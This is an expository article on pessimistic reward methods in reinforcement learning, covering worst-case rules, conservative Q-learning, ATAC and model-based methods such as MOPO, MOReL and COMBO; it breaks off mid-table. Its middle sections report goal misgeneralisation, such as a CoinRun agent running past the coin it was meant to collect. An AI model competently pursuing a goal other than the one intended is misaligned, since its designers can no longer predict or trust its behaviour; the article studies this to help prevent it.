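# Pessimism about reward when a policy's objective is never written down

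## What does pessimism about reward require, and what does an end-to-end policy lack?

Pessimism about reward is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by maximising a numerical score. Because the score usually captures only part of what the designers want, a pessimistic method considers several candidate scores, or a lower bound on one, and picks the behaviour that does best if the least favourable candidate is right. These methods require the system to have a score. Many widely used systems, including language models, act through a single neural network that turns an input into an output without consulting a score, so it is much less clear what pessimism could mean for them.

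### Policies, rewards and values

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process, a simple model of acting step by step. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds one from a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to probabilities over actions. Its return under a reward function r is the expected total reward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

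J(π, r) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The value function gives the same expectation for a particular starting state, or for a state and a first action. Reward therefore measures one step, while value covers everything that follows from it. If only captures are rewarded in chess, a move that captures nothing earns no reward but may still have a high value.

The intended reward scores outcomes by how much the designer wants them. Designers can rarely write it down in full, so training uses a substitute. This is either a formula the designer programs or a reward model, a network that learns to estimate the intended reward, often from people's comparisons between pairs of outputs.

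*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-based learner as one that first estimates how the environment responds, then plans as if the estimate were accurate. A model-free learner learns a value function or a policy directly, without this step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-free methods into value-based methods, which define the policy only indirectly through estimated values, and policy-optimisation methods, which represent the policy itself as a function with adjustable parameters.

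A model-free method can still choose actions by consulting estimated values. Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, keeps an estimated value for every action and takes the action with the highest one. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) calls these cached values. Someone who distrusts them can lower them, and the behaviour changes accordingly. Policy-optimisation methods often train a value-estimating network, the critic, alongside the policy, but the policy can act without it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the critic's role as steadying the learning updates.

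An end-to-end policy maps inputs directly to actions and uses no separate estimate of reward or value when it acts. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model this way, as a policy that maps prompts to probabilities over responses. A reward model may have shaped those probabilities during training, but deleting it afterwards would not change the language model's responses.

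### The worst-case rule

Suppose the evidence has not ruled out a set 𝓡 of reward functions, the uncertainty set. The worst-case rule picks the policy

π* = argmax over π of [ min over r in 𝓡 of J(π, r) ].

Economists and operations researchers call this the maximin criterion, and *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls the quantity in brackets a policy's security level.

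Suppose a delivery robot can take a known route along the pavement or a quicker, new route across a lawn. Its designers never mentioned lawns. There are two hypotheses about what they want, one in which crossing the lawn is fine and one in which the lawn matters a great deal.

| Route | Reward if the lawn is fine | Reward if the lawn matters | Average, with a 10% chance that it matters | Worst case |
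|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New | 9 | −20 | 6.1 | −20 |

If p is the probability that the lawn matters, the new route averages 9 − 29p, which beats 5 whenever p is below 4/29, or about 14%. The worst-case rule selects the pavement because its worst outcome is 5, while the new route's is −20. The rule doesn't use p, so its choice is the same at p = 0.1 and at p = 0.0001, as long as both hypotheses remain in the set. Tossing a coin between the routes is also worse than the pavement under this rule, since it averages −7.5 if the lawn matters.

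Randomising does help in other cases. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions and two candidate rewards. Under each candidate, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, but the action that earns 1 under the first candidate earns 0 under the second. Always choosing the same action guarantees only 0, while choosing each half the time guarantees an average of one half per step. So the rule is not simply a preference for the familiar option, although it often looks like one.

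*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that maximising expected reward over a distribution of reward functions is equivalent to planning with their mean, so the plan would not take the robot's uncertainty into account. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for grass, dirt and a target, and the robot later meets lava. The paper's method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Many weights on lava would have produced the same behaviour in the lava-free training world, so the method samples from them and plans for the worst of the sample. In simulated grid worlds, the robot avoided the lava far more often than one that took the written reward literally.

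It would also have avoided a pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede. Similarly, if the lawn is fine, the delivery robot gives up 4 on every trip, and the rule never prompts it to check.

How cautious the agent is depends on which hypotheses are in the set. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) defines an agent that ranks its hypotheses about the world by probability and keeps enough of the most probable ones to cover a chosen share of its belief, say 95%. If the robot sees a 10% chance that the lawn matters, the other hypothesis covers only 90%, so the robot keeps both and stays on the pavement, even though the lawn route is better on average. If the chance is 4%, the hypothesis that the lawn doesn't matter covers 96% by itself, so the robot drops the other one and drives across the grass.

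### A network with nothing to lower

A network trained on deliveries could replace the planner. It takes a camera image and outputs either "known" or "new". Internally, it computes a probability for each word, perhaps 0.3 and 0.7.

The worst-case rule cannot be applied here, because there is no row of rewards and no second column to take a minimum over. The 0.7 could reflect a large difference in reward during training, or it could come from imitating human drivers who took the lawn seven times in ten, so it is not a reward estimate. It also doesn't measure doubt about what the designers want, since a network can put 0.99 on "new" while the designers have no idea whether they mind about the lawn. An engineer can push the 0.7 down to 0.1, and that may be wise, but the engineer has then done the worst-case reasoning outside the network, with numbers that the network does not have.

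The rule first needs a represented reward or value for each option under each hypothesis. These numbers must also share a reference point, because adding a constant to every reward under one hypothesis doesn't change which policy is best under it, but can change which policy has the best worst case. For example, if we add 30 to both payoffs in the lawn-matters column, the known route still pays 25 more than the new one under that hypothesis. But the known route's worst case is now 5 and the new route's is 9, so the rule sends the robot across the lawn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem and tried several reference points; pegging every hypothesis to the average behaviour seen in training worked best in their tests. In the original table, the known route serves as the reference point because it pays 5 under both hypotheses. Another remedy is to score policies by regret, the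 shortfall against the best available alternative. The known route's largest regret is 4 and the new route's is 25, with or without the added constant.

A worst-case value is no use if the set of hypotheses it is computed from leaves out the true reward. If the hypothesis that the lawn matters were removed from the table, the worst-case rule would compare 9 with 5 and choose the lawn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method cannot be expected to work unless the hypotheses include a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

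The statistical version of pessimism has the same dependence. Chen and colleagues describe a learner that chooses between options using old data. It estimates each option's reward and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as observations of that option accumulate. With two options, noise of standard deviation 1 and a confidence parameter of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.09 for an option with a thousand observations and about 3 for an option with only one, so the learner is unlikely to choose an option because of a single lucky draw. The proof relies on every lowered estimate being below the true reward. If the noise is worse than the formula assumes, this condition can fail, and the guarantee no longer holds.

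Finally, the agent has to use the reward estimate when it chooses actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of the agent PlaNet. PlaNet generates candidate action sequences, predicts where each would lead with a learned model of the environment, adds up the reward that a separate learned reward model assigns, and refines its plan towards the sequences that score high. Replacing the reward model with a more pessimistic one changes the next plan.

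Including reward among a policy's inputs does not guarantee that the policy will respond to it as its designers want. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected one penalty after another, even though its observations included its past reward throughout.

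An end-to-end policy may have been trained with all of this even if it has none of it when it acts. Designers can apply pessimism while a critic or reward model exists, and the finished network will retain the effects. But the network cannot redo the calculation when it encounters a lawn that nobody considered during training.

### What the designer wants and what the policy pursues

So far the uncertainty has been about the intended reward. The goal a trained policy actually pursues is also unknown, and knowing one is not enough to infer the other.

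If the lava robot takes its written reward literally, we know exactly what goal it pursues. In one of the tests, that reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. But we can't learn how the engineer feels about lava from the written reward, or by examining the robot more closely.

An experiment with CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows the reverse. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) wanted an agent to get the coin. The reward was 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else, so the intended reward was fully known for the purposes of the experiment. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

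This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, defines it formally. The agent behaves like a maximiser of some reward R′ in both the training and test environments, but a maximiser of the true reward R would behave the same way only in the training environments. An agent that gets stuck in a corner has also failed, but it doesn't meet the definition because it isn't competently pursuing the wrong goal.

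This is awkward for pessimism, because even a correct uncertainty set over rewards doesn't predict what the policy will do. In CoinRun, the designers could have written down a set containing only the true reward, the coin, and they still could not have predicted from it that the agent would run past the coin. In the delivery case, a lower bound of −20 limits how bad driving over the lawn could be, but it doesn't help predict whether the network will do it. If someone then established that the network always takes the shortest path, they could predict its route but would be just as uncertain about the harm it might do.

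Even a value estimate trained alongside the policy may not reveal what the policy pursues. The designers wanted the CoinRun agent to get the coin, but Langosco and colleagues found that the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the critic's value estimates, which were highest near the wall at the end of the level. They then made that wall permeable. A policy seeking the states the critic rated highest would have stopped there or turned back, but this one kept moving right and went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralisation even where the critic has learned the true value function.

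### Three senses of "implicit objective"

Researchers often say that a trained policy has an "implicit objective." The term can mean at least three things, and arguments about pessimism go wrong when its meaning changes partway through.

An as-if reward is any reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. It describes behaviour without claiming that the network represents a reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of objects that never appeared together in training. They fitted one score per object, so that the larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the agent was to choose the higher-scoring object. The scores predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held back from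 the fitting. They summarise the behaviour well, but they don't imply that the network stores a score for anything. The goals that Shah and colleagues attribute to their agents are also as-if rewards, since their definition explicitly doesn't require an internal representation. More than one as-if reward can fit the same behaviour. For example, "move right" and "move to the wall" both fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour before the experiment with the permeable wall. Attempts to recover a reward from behaviour, or to predict from past behaviour what a policy will do in new conditions, work with as-if rewards.

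The implicit reward is narrower and comes from a particular way of training language models. It is defined by the log-ratio of a trained policy to its reference policy, the earlier model that training starts from and stays close to. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, uses it to learn from human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, as Huang and colleagues explain. Roughly, a response has a high implicit reward if training made it more likely. If the reference policy gives "new" a probability of 0.2 and the trained policy gives it 0.6, "new" scores well, and "known", which has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, scores badly. A training method can hedge this number, which is why it matters to the question of pessimistic training without a separate reward model. But the number depends on both policies. If the reference policy had already given "new" 0.6 and "known" 0.4, both implicit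 rewards would be zero, even though the trained policy would act the same way. The trained policy doesn't need the ratio or the reference policy to act.

An internal goal representation is a pattern in the network's activations that tracks a target and causally affects which actions the network chooses. The causal condition is needed because a network might encode where the coin is without using that information, and altering the pattern would then not change its behaviour. Ngo and colleagues set a stronger condition for planning towards internally-represented goals, which is that the policy must consistently select behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They argue that a single model-free network could in principle do this, with outcomes, predictions and plans all implicit in its weights and activations. Whether existing networks do so is an empirical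 question that matters for efforts to read goals from activations and to use a decoded goal for worst-case reasoning.

Such a pattern would be part of the computation that selects the action, whereas an as-if reward or an implicit reward need not be. It is therefore the most likely place to find a quantity that an end-to-end policy uses. But that quantity would still belong to the policy's own goal. Lowering it for the lawn might keep the delivery robot on the pavement, but someone would first have to know that the designers care about the grass.

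## How does a model-free learner become pessimistic?

Engineers often train an end-to-end policy alongside a critic, and they can lower the critic's estimates. Most research on how to do this comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has a fixed log of past experience and cannot try actions out. The log could be a hospital's treatment records or a year of delivery runs. Each entry holds a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The policy that produced the log, called the behaviour policy, may be a person, an older program or a mixture of several.

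### Why values inflate

A model-free learner estimates values by bootstrapping, which means building one estimate out of another. For each logged step it computes a target,

target = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the logged reward, s′ is the next state, and Q(s′, a′) is the critic's current estimate for taking action a′ there. It then moves its estimate for the logged action towards the target. The log supplies s′, but a′ comes from the policy in training, or is simply the action with the highest estimate, and the behaviour policy may never have tried it in that state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a randomly initialised estimate for such an action may happen to be high. The maximum then picks it, and no data exist to correct it.

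Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 1, and the critic's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 2.5 on average. The learner uses that estimate in the target for the previous step, which raises the estimate there, and the error spreads back through the log in the same way. With a discount factor of 0.99, an excess of 0.1 in every target can add up to 10.

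An online learner that overrated an action would try it, see its real value and revise the estimate. An offline learner can't make this correction, and *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the main difficulty of working offline. Online learners often raise uncertain estimates to encourage exploration, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Offline, the same optimism leads to confident choices that the data barely support, so pessimistic methods lower uncertain estimates instead.

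### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds a penalty to the critic's usual training loss. Each round fits the critic by minimising

α × (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the logged actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)².

All the averages run over states in the log. The squared term is the ordinary fit to the targets. The other term lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions in the log, and the penalty weight α sets the strength of this effect. If the policy matches the behaviour policy exactly, the two averages cancel and the penalty is zero.

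If the critic is a simple table with one entry per state and action, the minimum has an exact form. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1),

where π is the policy's probability for the action and β is the action's share of the log in that state. Here is one update with α = 0.1:

| Action | Target | Share of the log | Policy's probability | π/β − 1 | New estimate |
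|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.78 | 1.08 |
| Rare | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.80 |

The update reverses the critic's ranking, so it now assigns a higher value to the common action than to the rare one. The policy's expected value falls from 1.4 to about 0.86. If we average with the log's action frequencies instead, the value stays at 1.05, so the update penalises only the policy's departure from the log.

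The policy's expected value falls in this way unless the policy matches the log, because the average of π/β − 1 over the policy's own actions is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the critic's average over the policy's actions is a lower bound on the policy's true value at every logged state. The bound doesn't hold for each individual action. In the table, the common action's value rose from 1.0 to 1.08, so if 1.0 was correct, the critic now overestimates it. Kumar and colleagues accept this because the actor's training uses only the average. They also tried a loss without the term that raises the values of logged actions. It gives a lower bound for every action, but a much looser one. On one log from a simulated hopping robot, it underestimated the policy's value by 157, compared with 7 for the standard version.

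Whether the update produces a lower bound depends on α. Suppose the rare action's target of 1.5 came from a lucky entry and the action's true value is 0.5. The policy's true value is then 0.6, still below the new estimate of 0.86. The update has corrected the preference between actions, but a lower bound would take an α of about 0.15. If the target of 1.5 was correct, the same update has turned the policy away from the better action.

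A single update doesn't settle the policy either, because the penalty changes with the policy. If the policy moved to 0.8 on the common action and 0.2 on the rare one, the next update from the same targets would put the rare action back up to 1.40. Kumar and colleagues show that the objective of the whole procedure is the return estimated from the log, minus α times a measure of how far the policy departs from the log. In this one-step example, the best policy under that objective takes the rare action every time when α is 0.01, about a third of the time when α is 0.1, and 12% of the time when α is 1, which is barely more often than in the log.

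In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On a log that mixed random and expert walking, CQL scored 91 and the next best method scored 3. In a medium-sized maze, CQL scored 61 and every other method scored 0. When trained on 1% of the logged play of the Atari game Q*bert, it scored about 14,000 points, and the next best method scored 384. The gains were small on logs from a single policy, and an older method did slightly better on logs of random hopping. The proofs cover tables, linear critics and some neural networks, but Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work.

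### Counts and ensembles

A simpler penalty, like the one in Chen and colleagues' example, depends only on how many observations the learner has. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that, as long as the confidence intervals hold, the learner falls short of the best option by at most as much as it underrates that option. In Chen and colleagues' example, a thousand observations of the best option would limit the shortfall to about 0.18, however poor the data on everything else. A learner that picks the option with the highest average needs good data on every option.

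*Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) puts a penalty of this kind inside the Q-learning target, and the penalty shrinks as the log contains more visits to the same state and action. The paper's guarantee requires the log to cover what an optimal policy would do, but not everything any policy might do. Similar coverage conditions appear in work on training from preferences. The amount of data needed grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64. A refined version of the algorithm reduces this to the fourth power when the target accuracy is high enough.

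Counts are little use when the states are camera images, since almost every image occurs only once. Engineers often use an ensemble instead, training several critics from different random starting points and taking the lowest estimate. The estimates should differ more where data are scarce, so taking the lowest should act like a penalty for missing data. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, describes the well-known version with two critics as a way to reduce the bias from taking maxima.

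In Kumar and colleagues' tests, ensembles alone didn't prevent overestimation. On one hopping log, the minimum of two critics overestimated the policy's value by 3.7 million, and the minimum of twenty still overestimated it by 24,000. CQL underestimated it by 43. Critics trained on the same log with targets built the same way can share an error, so even the lowest of twenty estimates may be far too high.

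### Worst cases that fit the data

Lowering every estimate separately can also be too cautious. Imagine that a robot leaves its depot by the left or the right road with equal probability. The data show that exactly one road is blocked, but not which. An open road gives a reward of 1 and a blocked one gives 0. If the learner assumes the worst case for each road separately, it estimates a reward of 0 for both roads, and therefore for the policy. But the policy's average reward is 0.5 whichever road is blocked.

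Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by taking the worst case over whole value functions. For each policy, they keep the value functions that are approximately consistent with the log, meaning that the value at each step roughly equals the logged reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. They then choose

π* = argmax over π of [ min over consistent f of f(s₀, π) ],

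where s₀ is the starting state. This is the worst-case rule from the previous section, with value functions in place of rewards. The minimum applies once, at the start, so a policy's pessimistic value has to come from a single account of the environment.

The method can do nearly as well as any policy that the log covers, and the error halves when the data quadruple. But the guarantee assumes that the learner's family of value functions is closed under the bootstrapping step, meaning that if we build targets from any function in the family, some member must fit them well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* notes that enlarging the family can worsen violations of this assumption, whereas in ordinary prediction a larger network can represent the truth at least as well as a smaller one. The exact method is also impractical because it searches over all policies, so Xie and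 colleagues supply an approximate version.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change what the worst case measures. Their method, ATAC, trains an actor against a hostile critic. The critic's loss is the average of

f(s, the policy's action) − f(s, the logged action),

plus a weight times the critic's inconsistency with the log. Minimising it produces a critic that fits the data reasonably well but makes the actor look as bad as possible compared with the behaviour policy. The actor then trains to maximise the same difference.

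Comparing the actor with the behaviour policy guarantees that the actor does no worse than that policy, provided the actor's true value function is among the critics that training could have found. An actor that copied the behaviour policy would have a difference of exactly zero under every critic, so the best actor's worst case is at least zero. The true difference is at least as large as the worst case, so it is also at least zero. This argument works for any weight on consistency, including zero, where ATAC ignores the rewards and imitates the log. With limited data, a small error remains, and the weight must not grow too fast.

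In tests on D4RL, ATAC scored 102.5 on a hopping dataset whose logged behaviour averaged 14.9, and CQL scored 48.6. On another hopping dataset, where the logged behaviour averaged 64.7, ATAC scored 111.9, but a variant that used the policy's value alone instead of the difference scored 46.5. ATAC scored below the behaviour policy on all eight robot-hand datasets built from human demonstrations, including one where it scored 0.1 and the demonstrators scored 86.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their policy network could not represent how the demonstrators behaved, which would break an assumption of the proof. They also chose the consistency weight for each dataset by trying policies in the simulator, which a hospital with only its records could not do.

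### Model-free methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still treats inflated values as a problem. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces them, as Kumar and colleagues did, to actions that the learned policy proposes but that don't appear in the log. Many researchers now also worry about too much pessimism. Xie and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that it can be as damaging as too little, because it prevents the learner from finding good policies.

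Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticise CQL for this and for its sensitivity to α. Several successors to CQL had tried to soften its penalty, often by estimating the behaviour policy or adding networks. Kim and Oh keep the penalty and compute targets over several consecutive logged steps. This pulls the estimates towards the behaviour policy's own values, so a smaller penalty is enough. Across fifteen D4RL locomotion datasets, their method averaged 83, compared with 67 for CQL and 50 for plain imitation. It was also much less sensitive to α. However, on a log of demonstrations of a robot hand moving an object, every method in their table scored 0.2 or less.

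Kim and Oh found another drawback of heavy pessimism when they let trained agents resume learning in the environment. After CQL training, the agents' performance dropped at the start of this phase, and it dropped more with a larger α.

D4RL no longer separates methods as well as it did in 2020. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL's standard tasks as saturated since 2024 and relies on OGBench, a harder suite. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls D4RL the standard benchmark for continuous control, and many papers use both benchmarks. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, tests on 55 OGBench tasks and 23 D4RL tasks. It compares its method with 17 others but includes CQL only on D4RL.

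Many of the newer methods focus on the form of the actor. A flow policy learns to transform random noise into an action, which lets it represent several quite different ways of doing a task. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one such policy averaged 68 over six OGBench tasks, ahead of 63 and 47 for two strong rivals. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports results for eight methods on tasks in which a simulated arm handles two cubes. Its own method scored 97 on the first task, while implicit Q-learning, an older method that never evaluates unseen actions, scored 27. None of the eight averaged more than 30 on the fourth task. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each of its own runs, which somewhat inflates its method's scores.

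*A Tutorial* reports that normalising a network's internal features, or periodically resetting the network, could partly replace explicit critic penalties. If so, some of the inflation that CQL suppresses comes from unstable training as well as from missing data, and a critic's lowered value may not measure only what the data leave unknown.

### The logged reward is taken as correct

All of these methods treat the logged rewards as correct. Suppose the delivery log contains a thousand lawn crossings, each with a reward of 9, because whoever programmed the reward forgot about the lawn. After a count-based penalty, the learner still values a crossing at roughly 8.9, and more crossings would shrink the penalty further. If the lawn matters, the true value is −20. CQL could raise the estimate, since it pushes up the value of any action that is more frequent in the log than under the policy. Xie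 and colleagues' method keeps only value functions that agree with the logged rewards, so it rules out any in which the lawn matters.

The hedge therefore covers missing data but not errors in the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) report results that seem at first to contradict this. They trained about 16,000 agents, many on logs in which they had replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated rewards. On several hopping and walking logs, some of these agents still beat both the behaviour policy and plain imitation.

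Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid world that contains a key and some lava. Whoever collected the data stopped each run that touched the lava, so the longest runs in the log were those that reached the key. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to anything that leads outside the data, including runs that stop early. The learner therefore favours long runs and goes to the key, even if its rewards are the reverse of the true ones. More generally, a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the logged reward subject to staying within the data, so the reward hardly matters if every policy that stays within the data is good.

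This protection comes from how people collected the data. In the logs of a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, every run has the same length, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Logs with more varied behaviour also gave less protection, because they left more ways to stay within the data. Protection also depended on the learning method, and CQL failed almost completely on the walking logs when given wrong rewards. A pessimistic delivery robot might keep off the lawn despite a faulty reward if supervisors had stopped every run that touched the grass, but pessimism would give it no reason to avoid the lawn if drivers had crossed it routinely. Li and colleagues warn that a bias in the data can also conflict with what the user wants, and then even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

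Their result also means that a high benchmark score on a hopping log may partly reflect which runs the log contains, rather than how well the method maximises reward. Li and colleagues suggest also training each method on wrong rewards as a control.

### What the deployed actor keeps

In the actor-critic form of CQL, the critic affects the actor only during training. Training adjusts the actor to give more probability to actions to which the critic assigns high values. The finished actor takes in a state and outputs probabilities over actions without using the critic, so engineers can normally discard the critic after training.

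The version of CQL that Kumar and colleagues used for Atari games has no separate actor. Like ordinary Q-learning, it chooses actions directly from its value estimates, so the agent still uses the conservative estimates when it plays. The same penalty can therefore produce an agent that uses lowered estimates to choose its actions or one that only behaves as if it did.

The actor's probabilities no longer show where its caution came from, because plain imitation could have produced the same numbers, as with the delivery network's 0.7. Nobody can tell from the actor alone whether it avoids an action because the data were sparse or because the logged rewards were low. Making it more cautious by raising α requires training it again.

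Another problem is that CQL's penalty applies at states in the log, while a deployed policy may encounter unfamiliar ones, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) extends the penalty to states missing from the log, to steer the agent back to familiar ones. This may give the actor a useful tendency, but the actor still has no estimate of its own.

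Engineers can keep the critic if they have a use for it. Kim and Oh use theirs to start a further round of training in the environment. Engineers could also use a critic to screen an actor's proposed actions, although the combined system would then rely on a value estimate and no longer be end-to-end. The critic would still estimate the logged reward, so if that reward was 9 for every lawn crossing, the critic would let the crossing through too. Its lower bound would also be weak evidence of what the actor pursues, as with the CoinRun agent and its critic.

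## What changes when the agent carries its own reward and value predictors?

Some agents, such as the TD-MPC family of robot controllers, keep their reward and value predictors after training and use them to choose every action. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (Feng, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent of this kind that learns five networks. One compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. Another predicts the next latent state after a given action. A reward predictor estimates the reward for that step, a value predictor estimates the total reward afterwards, and a small policy network suggests promising actions.

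To act, the agent generates many short action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and gives each the score

R₀ + γR₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹Rₕ₋₁ + γʰQₕ,

where the R terms are predicted rewards and Qₕ is the predicted value at the end of the sequence. It then generates more sequences like the best ones. PlaNet, the planning agent from the first section, does much the same without a value predictor. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, uses its learned predictors to search a tree of possible moves.

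Dreamer, another DeepMind agent, learns similar predictors but uses them only in training. It trains its actor on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states that the model predicts. At deployment, the actor works alone as an end-to-end policy, even though its training relied on predicted rewards throughout.

### Search at deployment

An engineer can make a searching agent more cautious by changing one number, without changing any of its networks. Feng and colleagues train several value networks and reduce each reward and value in the score by λ times the standard deviation of the networks' estimates. Suppose the delivery robot's planner gives the known pavement route a score of 5 with a spread of 0.5, and the lawn route a score of 9 with a spread of 4. With λ = 0.5, the lawn route scores higher, at 7 against 4.75. With λ = 2, the pavement route scores higher, at 4 against 1. Dreamer's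 actor contains no λ, so making it more cautious in this way would require retraining it.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm. Before any new practice, the arm succeeded at a reaching task 72% of the time, compared with 50% under ordinary TD-MPC. On a harder task, picking up an object among unfamiliar distractors, its success rate rose from 22% to 67% after 20 trials. When the object had an unfamiliar colour, the arm never succeeded, even after 20 trials. Feng and colleagues also changed how the value networks learn, so the comparison with TD-MPC doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

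The right λ depends on the size of the values. *TD-MPC2* (2023) trains one model on many tasks and uses the same penalty, but it replaces the fixed λ with a coefficient that doesn't depend on the task, because estimated values can differ enormously between tasks. The adjustment can also be optimistic. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) updates a world model during deployment to fit recent observations and to make the goal look easier to reach. The weight on optimism is also hard to choose, since a fixed weight can let either aim dominate the other.

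The planner searches for high-scoring actions at every step, so it may choose actions that score well only because the predictors are wrong. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes overestimating the value of actions outside the logged data as a key challenge for planners of this kind.

### Three ways to lower a model's promises

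Most pessimistic work with learned models trains an actor, and the methods differ in which prediction they distrust. MOPO distrusts the dynamics, the prediction of what happens next. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the actor inside the learned model with the reward

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action. They derive the penalty by comparing a policy's return in the model with its return in reality. At each step, the two differ by γ times the difference between the real value of the predicted next state and the real value of the actual one. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and γ is 0.99, no value can exceed 100, so a unit of model error can cost at most 99. Setting λ to 99 then makes the penalised return a lower bound on the real one. The trained policy also does at least as well as any other policy minus twice that policy's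 total penalty, so it can leave the logged data wherever the model stays accurate.

Nobody can compute u exactly. Several networks each predict the next state and a standard deviation, and MOPO uses the largest standard deviation in place of u. Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand and say that this substitute has no guarantee.

"MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization" tested its method on a log of HalfCheetah running, after changing the reward to favour jumping. The best run in the log had a return of 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO reached 4,017, the same method without the penalty reached 2,971, and the best competing model-free method reached 1,070. On a hopping log that included expert runs, however, MOPO scored 24, while the unpenalised version scored 56 and plain imitation scored 112.

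*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) is also pessimistic about the dynamics, but it uses a threshold instead of a sliding penalty. It marks a state-action pair as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below some limit. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards in HALT add up to −100. Yu and colleagues argue that MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, which HALT prevents.

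Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this altered model is approximately a lower bound on its real value, but the approximation can be very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a permitted model error of 0.01, the bound may be wrong by 198, even though returns can only range from −100 to 100. Reducing this to 1 would require a permitted error of about 0.00005. In practice, the method still achieved the best results on 12 of 20 benchmark datasets.

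*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applies pessimism to the value estimates instead of the dynamics model. It extends conservative Q-learning to imagined rollouts, training the critic to lower the values of states and actions that the model generates and raise those of logged ones, so it needs no estimate of the model's error. With a large enough penalty, the critic's estimate of the policy's average value over starting states is a lower bound on the true average, though the critic may still overestimate particular states. COMBO scored 5,309 on the HalfCheetah jumping task. Trained on a log of a robot arm opening a door, it also learned to close one, succeeding 98% of the time, compared with 66% for MOPO and 43% for MOReL.

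| Method | What it lowers | What the doubt concerns | Adjustable at deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | The reward, by estimated model error | Dynamics | No, the actor acts alone |
| MOReL | The outcome of any unfamiliar action | Dynamics | Only if the agent searches the altered model when it acts |
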